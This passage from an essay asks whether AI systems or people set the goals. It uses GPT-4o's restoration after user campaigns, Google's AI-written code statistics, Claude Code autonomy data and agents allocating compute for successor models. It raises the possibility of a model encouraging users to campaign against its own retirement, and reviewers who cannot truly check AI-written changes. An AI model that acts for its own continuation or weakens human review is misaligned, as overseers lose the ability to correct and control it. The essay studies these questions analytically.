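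When OpenAI retired GPT-4o on 7 August 2025, many of these users grieved as if a friend or lover had died. Users campaigned for its return, and OpenAI restored it within days. Lopez suspects that this may not have been luck and warns that future models will know the tactic works. But customers also campaign for products that can't want anything. In 1985 Coca-Cola brought back its original recipe less than three months after replacing it, because so many people complained. A chatbot, however, can help users write their complaints, so a better test would compare two equally friendly models, only one of which encouraged its users to protest.

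### Directing AI agents at work

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of what AI does and what people change. According to The Decoder, AI generated 25% of Google's new code in October 2024, 50% by autumn 2025 and later 75%, with human developers reviewing it. These figures measure how much of the work AI does, but as with the shared wheelchair, the component that does the work need not be the one that sets the goal.

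Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, a figure that comes closer to measuring who steers. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, likewise concludes that AI was automating some parts of AI research while humans remained involved.

However, the 88% figure counts steering and contributing together. An engineer who changed the purpose of a piece of code would count the same as one who fixed a small error in it. The remaining 12% don't necessarily reflect an AI's goals either, since a person may have requested the change and been satisfied with the first attempt. A fall to 50% next year could mean that the agents had become better at understanding what engineers wanted, or that the engineers had stopped checking.

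People can also steer less often without losing control. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. New users let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong, though they may also have had different tasks from new users.

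Human oversight works only if people can tell when something is wrong. A Google employee told 404 Media that AI had removed the bottleneck in writing code but that human review, among other things, had become one. According to the same report, reviewers struggle with large AI-written changes because nobody wrote the code and so nobody understands it. A reviewer may therefore have little real authority over such a change despite having the formal authority to approve it. In NYU's *Google Developers Find That with AI, Judgment Is More Important Than JavaScript*, the computer scientist Julian Togelius says managing several agents can leave developers with less agency because they no longer control their own time.

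Decisions about resources may matter more than individual lines of code. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports that AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop new Gemini models. DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's progress, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). An agent that allocated computing power among experiments could influence later models even if a person reviewed all the code.

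### What is missing from the logs

Logs record who suggested something, who accepted it and who changed it, but not what would have happened without the assistant. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot about leaving their partners, it encourages all of them to leave, and 300 do. The logs would be the same whether 290 or only 100 of those people would have left anyway, but the chatbot would have caused 10 breakups in the first case and 200 in the second.

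A log also begins with the user's first message. If a woman asks for help writing to her landlord to end her lease, she may have wanted to move for years, or she may have got the idea from the same chatbot a month earlier. Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't have distinguished between these two cases. A record of all her conversations with the chatbot would help, but it would still leave out what she told other people, such as her sister.

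*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) draws on detailed ethnographic data from 51 people who used chatbots every day. Interviews in this kind of work can reveal why people hand over a task and whether they feel more capable afterwards, but people can be wrong about where their wishes came from.

Companies could fill both gaps with methods they already have. When they test a new version of an assistant on a random half of their users, the other half is a comparison group. If they also asked everyone about their goals for the coming year, once before the test and again at the end of the year, they could see whether the new version had helped people reach those goals or had changed them.
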